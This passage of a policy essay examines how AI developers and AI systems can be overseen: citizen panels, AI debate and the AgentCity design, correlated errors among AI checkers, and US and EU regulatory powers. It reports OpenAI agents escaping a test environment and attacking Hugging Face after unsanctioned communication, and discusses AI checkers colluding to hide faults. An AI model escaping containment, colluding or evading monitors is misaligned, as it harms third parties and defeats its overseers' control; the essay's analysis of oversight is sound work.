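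Those jurors chose between benefits they could understand. A panel could likewise decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident is acceptable in return for a new medicine. But it could not easily tell whether the test behind that figure was any good, and it might believe the more confident expert. Hearing experts from both the developer and its critics would help, since each would have a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

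The panel would also need to see confidential evidence. Courts already show trade secrets to jurors and restrict what they may repeat, but each jury hears only one case. A panel that met before every major release would need many more members, or would gradually become a small group of part-time experts whom companies could get to know.

### AI systems that check one another

AI systems can read far more records than a citizen panel could, which makes them tempting auditors of other AI systems. Computer scientists have divided work among programs for decades. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, cite IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by having specialised components compete to produce the best answer. They argue that when such systems make decisions that affect people, their design also determines who gets information, who has power and who can challenge a decision.

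A developer can reward an AI program for finding faults, even though the program has no career to advance. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each would be rewarded for exposing the other's errors. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version in 2024, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges who saw a debate answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who had neither the story nor the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, but many disputes about AI safety have no agreed text to quote.

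*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a different division of work for AI agents that belong to many owners and work together online, where no single person can see everything that happens. In this design, agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge the results.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same three branches and applies them to a company reconciling its accounts across several countries. AI agents would divide the job and set its terms. Software would convert the currencies and collect the bank data. People would then check the finished accounts against the company's own controls and each country's laws.

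In AgentCity, at least five agents must sponsor a proposal. The agents discuss it and rank the alternatives, and at least 60 per cent of them must vote. Software rejects any result that breaks basic rules, which humans wrote and the agents cannot change. The result becomes a smart contract, a program on a shared public ledger. The main attraction of the design is that anyone can read the rules in the contract, even if they cannot follow the agents' reasoning.

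Agents then bid for the work, and software records what they do. Each agent's human owner puts down a deposit, which the owner can lose if the agent cheats. Ruan and Zhang's condition for deterrence is essentially the same as in the gravel town. The expected penalty must exceed the gain from cheating.

A panel of at least five judges can freeze an agent's work and punish its owner. Ruan and Zhang recommend seven, each with their own deposit, and calculate that bribing enough of them would cost at least two-thirds of a project's value. On a project worth 700, each of the seven judges would deposit 100, and a briber who needed five of them would have to pay at least 500. Someone who could steal 600 could still profit, although Ruan and Zhang call such bribery economically irrational.

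Nobody has yet shown that the design works. Ruan and Zhang planned to run 200 agents through 200 rounds of shared work under four sets of rules, from no governance to all three branches. They planned to repeat each version ten times and add fifteen hostile agents halfway through, five of them voting as a bloc. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they report only small pilot studies, with a sample of five and mock contracts, and say the main ones are still in progress. The main experiments also replace the human judges with a program that follows fixed rules, so they cannot show whether people would judge well.

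### When the checkers share a blind spot

Dividing power among AI systems works badly if the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10 per cent of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, only one fault in a thousand will get past all three. But if they share a blind spot covering 8 per cent of faults, at least 8 per cent will get past all three, so the two extra checkers add little.

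Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that agents checking one another's work will make almost perfectly correlated errors if they all run on the same underlying model. They recommend using models from several developers. This is sensible but may not be enough, because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

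A shared background can also bias a judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2025 exercise in which Claude scored both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, even though Claude usually had no information about which was which.

Systems that can detect a fault may still collude to hide it. This risk is more than theoretical, since OpenAI's agents communicated without permission before the attack on Hugging Face. Ruan and Zhang would look for groups of agents that vote suspiciously alike, but they acknowledge that a small group might escape notice. They also assume that the agents running the voting are trustworthy, and leave the case where those agents are corrupt to later work. If most of the voting agents turn hostile and the human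 judges also fail, the design has no further defence.

An overseer can look for blind spots that checkers share by planting faults, as an employer might to test a human inspector, and counting how often all the checkers miss the same fault. That figure is more informative than each checker's individual score.

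## What powers do governments hold over AI developers, and who checks the governments?

A government can force a developer to withdraw a dangerous AI model if it has the legal power to do so. A competitor, an employee or another AI system might expose such a model, but none of them can lawfully force its withdrawal. By December 2026 the European Union had the power to force withdrawals, and three American states had passed narrower laws. The US executive had restricted access to new models, although Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

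### Who sets the rules, and who enforces them?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives its regulator the widest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and test models, or appoint experts to test them. The Commission can then tell the developer to fix the model, restrict its sale or withdraw it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Montesquieu would have distrusted this arrangement, because one institution inspects, orders and fines. A company that objects has to go to the EU's courts.

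The American state laws rely more on the companies' own promises. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that these laws don't guarantee that a framework is adequate. Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028. Those audits should show whether companies keep their promises, but a company that promises little will find its audit easy to pass.

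California legislators have also considered how to regulate the auditors. The version of SB 813 introduced in 2025 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has called for "self-policing".

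The most developed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. An under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license private verifiers. A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A heavily funded company with nothing yet to sell would not have to hire a verifier, because the threshold requires revenue as well as spending.

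The developer would choose and pay its verifier, as the factories in Gujarat once did. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved unsafe models. Victims of a disaster, however, could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. ARI wants developers to pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and it opposes immunity for verifiers once public safety depends on their work. It also wants government examiners to do all the inspections at first, because it thinks there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet.

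| Regime | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | Who can order a halt | Who punishes | Who hears appeals | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU law, with a voluntary code of practice | AI Office or its experts | Commission | Commission | EU courts | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mostly the developer, in its own framework | Outside auditors, in Illinois only, from 2028 | Nobody without a court | Courts, if the state sues | Higher state courts | California's in force; New York's from 1 January 2027; Illinois's passed |
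| White House Accord | The signatories | Internal and external auditors | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Verifier hired by the developer | Secretary of commerce | Courts, if federal or state lawyers sue | Federal courts in Washington | Proposed |
| ARI's blueprint | Federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Senior officials, for 72 hours before they must go to court | Government | Courts | Proposed |

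### A release against the auditor's advice

Suppose the auditor who found the hospital flaw tells the developer to wait, and the developer releases the model on time anyway.

In Europe, the Commission could ask for her report, test the model and tell the company to repair or withdraw it. If the company had a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, refusing could cost it €1.2 billion. But the Commission would first have to learn of the warning, and people would already be using the model.

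In California, the result would depend mainly on what the company had promised in its framework. If it had promised never to release a model over an auditor's objection, the attorney general could ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it had promised only to consider the auditor's advice, the release might be lawful. In Illinois, an auditor could record from 2028 onwards that the company had ignored a warning, but perhaps not until months later. New York's law would not yet apply to a release in December 2026. Under the Accord, an external auditor could object, but nobody could enforce the objection.

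The FRONTIER Act would treat the case in one of two ways, depending on how much harm the flaw could do. If the verifier decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model immediately. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A flaw that endangered a few patients in one hospital would not meet that definition.

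For a smaller danger, the verifier would send its report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say what it intended to do, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would also have to publish the report with its secrets removed. This would improve on the position of embedded evaluators, who have no announced right to a reply by a fixed date. The bill would punish the company for failing to reply, but the company could reject the advice without penalty unless it had also broken its own framework or a later regulation required the repair.

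Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted licensed verifiers for years, supports the bill but sees a similar weakness. It wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

ARI would require the developer to halt while the two sides settled a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. That would protect the hospital's patients best, but a mistaken auditor could hold up a harmless model. An order to withdraw a model also works only if the developer can shut it down. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to do so, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

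### Lawsuits after the harm

On 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He used existing law, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones.

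OpenAI accepts that its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The state and the company dispute what OpenAI knew beforehand and whether it broke the law. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

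Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop and repeated in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even an official with legal powers may know less about a company than the evaluators it invites in. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

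The suit tests whether a state will act against an industry that helps fund it. AI investment has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, the Los Angeles Times reports, and half of the venture capital behind this went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta had also helped approve OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. In return, the company signed a binding agreement on security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report. Bonta sued despite the state's gains from AI investment and his part in the restructuring, but the agreement had not prevented the attack.

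Other states have put pressure on OpenAI too. Pennsylvania has joined a group of states demanding answers about the attack, according to its attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The attorney general, Dave Sunday, is a Republican and Bonta is a Democrat, so officials in both parties are concerned about the attack. The announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the agents had escaped from a test. Rules that apply only to released models would therefore not have covered the attack.

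The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating AI developers. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The inquiry does not mean that any of them broke the law.

### The Fable restriction

In June 2026 the Trump administration took a much faster route, withdrawing public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, and citing security fears. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that the president had already signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. After Fable's withdrawal, OpenAI appeared to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

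Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, criticised this in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that a programme that officials called voluntary had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. He expected officials without a standard to refuse every request for general release. He also doubted the government could write a good standard soon. Its centre for testing AI models had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis, and senior officials had dismissed its new head within days of hiring him.

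Ball was about to join OpenAI, one of the companies affected, and he is affiliated with Fathom, which favors the system of private verifiers he recommends. But he calls the administration's security concerns legitimate and serious, which makes his criticism of its methods more credible. ARI, which wants stronger federal regulation than he does, also complains that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

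The government was not a neutral overseer of Anthropic. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* says the Defense Department retaliated against the company for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and tried to designate it a supply-chain risk. The restriction on OpenAI's model suggests that officials were not simply punishing Anthropic in June, and Ball attributes their actions to real advances in AI. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether the administration treated the two companies alike.

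Sparta's ephors had the same speed and discretion. The administration could act before anyone suffered harm, which California's courts could not do for Hugging Face. But when a company gives in to an informal request, it has no formal order to challenge, and a judge has no written reasons to examine.

### Limits on the power to block

The FRONTIER Act would set rules for such interventions. The secretary of commerce could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to publish a final order with written findings. That order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding based on the facts at the time. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, so the developer would know what to fix.

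The developer could ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the secretary would have to justify the provisional order. But the developer could not go to court until there was a final order, unless it claimed that the law itself violated the constitution. If a model earned most of its money in its first five months, a 45-day provisional order would use up 30 per cent of that time before a judge could hear the case. A secretary who let the order expire might never have to defend it in court. The bill limits this tactic by forbidding a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

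ARI would send the case to a judge sooner. Its emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. An order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed time. To get the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent. The judge would have to weigh difficult technical evidence quickly, and might simply trust the government's experts. ARI would also have the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so legislators would have to reconsider powers that might no longer be needed.

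The FRONTIER Act would explicitly bind the president. Nobody in the federal government could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure, and a developer could sue if anyone tried. This would make it harder to repeat the Fable restriction on the same grounds. But the rule covers only restrictions based largely on that kind of risk, so a president might avoid it by giving a different reason, such as trade policy or a supplier's reliability.

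The secretary, who serves the president, would hold most of the power. The secretary would appoint the under secretary and have to consult them about an emergency order, but could ignore their advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also criticises the bill for letting the under secretary raise the computing threshold for regulated models but not lower it. Ball points out that developers need ever less computing power to reach the same capability, so a future model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

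Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. Legislators from the president's party may be reluctant to object, but after January 2027 they will be in the minority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

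### Oversight that does not rest on one executive

An Asterisk article argues that oversight should keep working even when a president is hostile to it or abuses it. President Biden's executive order on AI did not meet this standard, since Trump rescinded it within a week of taking office. The article supports a bill to protect AI workers who report serious dangers, even if no law has been broken. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department first, but could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Officials could therefore delay a case but could not block it by never deciding. They could still rush out a decision against the worker just before the deadline.

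Asterisk also proposes that Congress restore its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave legislators independent technical advice from the 1970s until 1995, when Congress defunded it. A legislature that depends on the executive's experts cannot easily tell whether an emergency order is justified. Another proposal would fund technical help for state attorneys general, probably through the FTC. Relying on the FTC is a weak point, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Asterisk proposes protecting the programme by statute, but a president who controlled the agency might still influence it.

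Divided enforcement makes it harder for a company to escape by winning over one official. If ten attorneys general each had an independent 25 per cent chance of suing over a real violation, the chance that at least one would sue would be about 94 per cent. But if each also had an independent 5 per cent chance of bringing a baseless case, the company would face at least one baseless case about 40 per cent of the time. Asterisk accepts that spreading authority has a similar drawback, since it can slow down good policy as well as bad.

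The federal executive has tried to weaken the states' power to regulate AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws counted as "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress has been more protective of the states' power. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

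The FRONTIER Act first proposed to stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, under which the federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would still apply. The full text was not yet public at the end of the month. If the change lasts, states could still act when a federal administration would not. But they could not stop that administration from blocking a model, because their independent powers restrain developers more than they restrain the federal government.

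### The case against new powers

In September, Trump rejected the industry leaders' calls for a slowdown. He said strong regulation could bankrupt their companies and called warnings of an AI takeover a "hoax", WLRN reports.

Ball argues that blocking releases may make AI less safe in the long run, because developers learn which safeguards work by watching many people use a model. He says Anthropic could have improved Fable's restrictions faster if the public had kept access. He also fears that only the government and a few large companies will have the best models. Public use does reveal faults that testers miss, but it is a poor way to learn about a fault that could kill many people the first time someone exploits it.

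The cost could also be very large. Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that investors are building data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell their models around the world. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA predicts.

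At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argued for uniform rules, saying that inconsistent state rules would be especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a serious problem for laws that affect ordinary software companies, but much less so for rules that cover only the few companies able to spend billions of dollars on AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states can try different approaches and show Congress what works. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

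The most troubling objection is that an administration could use a power created to stop dangerous models to punish a company that had offended the president. The Fable episode makes this fear reasonable, but it also shows that an administration can block a model without a new law. A statute with a published standard, an expiry date and a right to go to court would give the developer ways to resist that it lacked in June. But the statute could also make blocking a model seem routine, and an administration that wanted to avoid its limits could still make informal requests.

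The present Congress is unlikely to settle the matter. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee in September, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for frontier safety rules in both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while the parties share power. If the president vetoed a bill that limited his power to block models, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Based on the November results, that would take every Democrat and about 31 Republicans in the House, along with 11 Republicans in the Senate.
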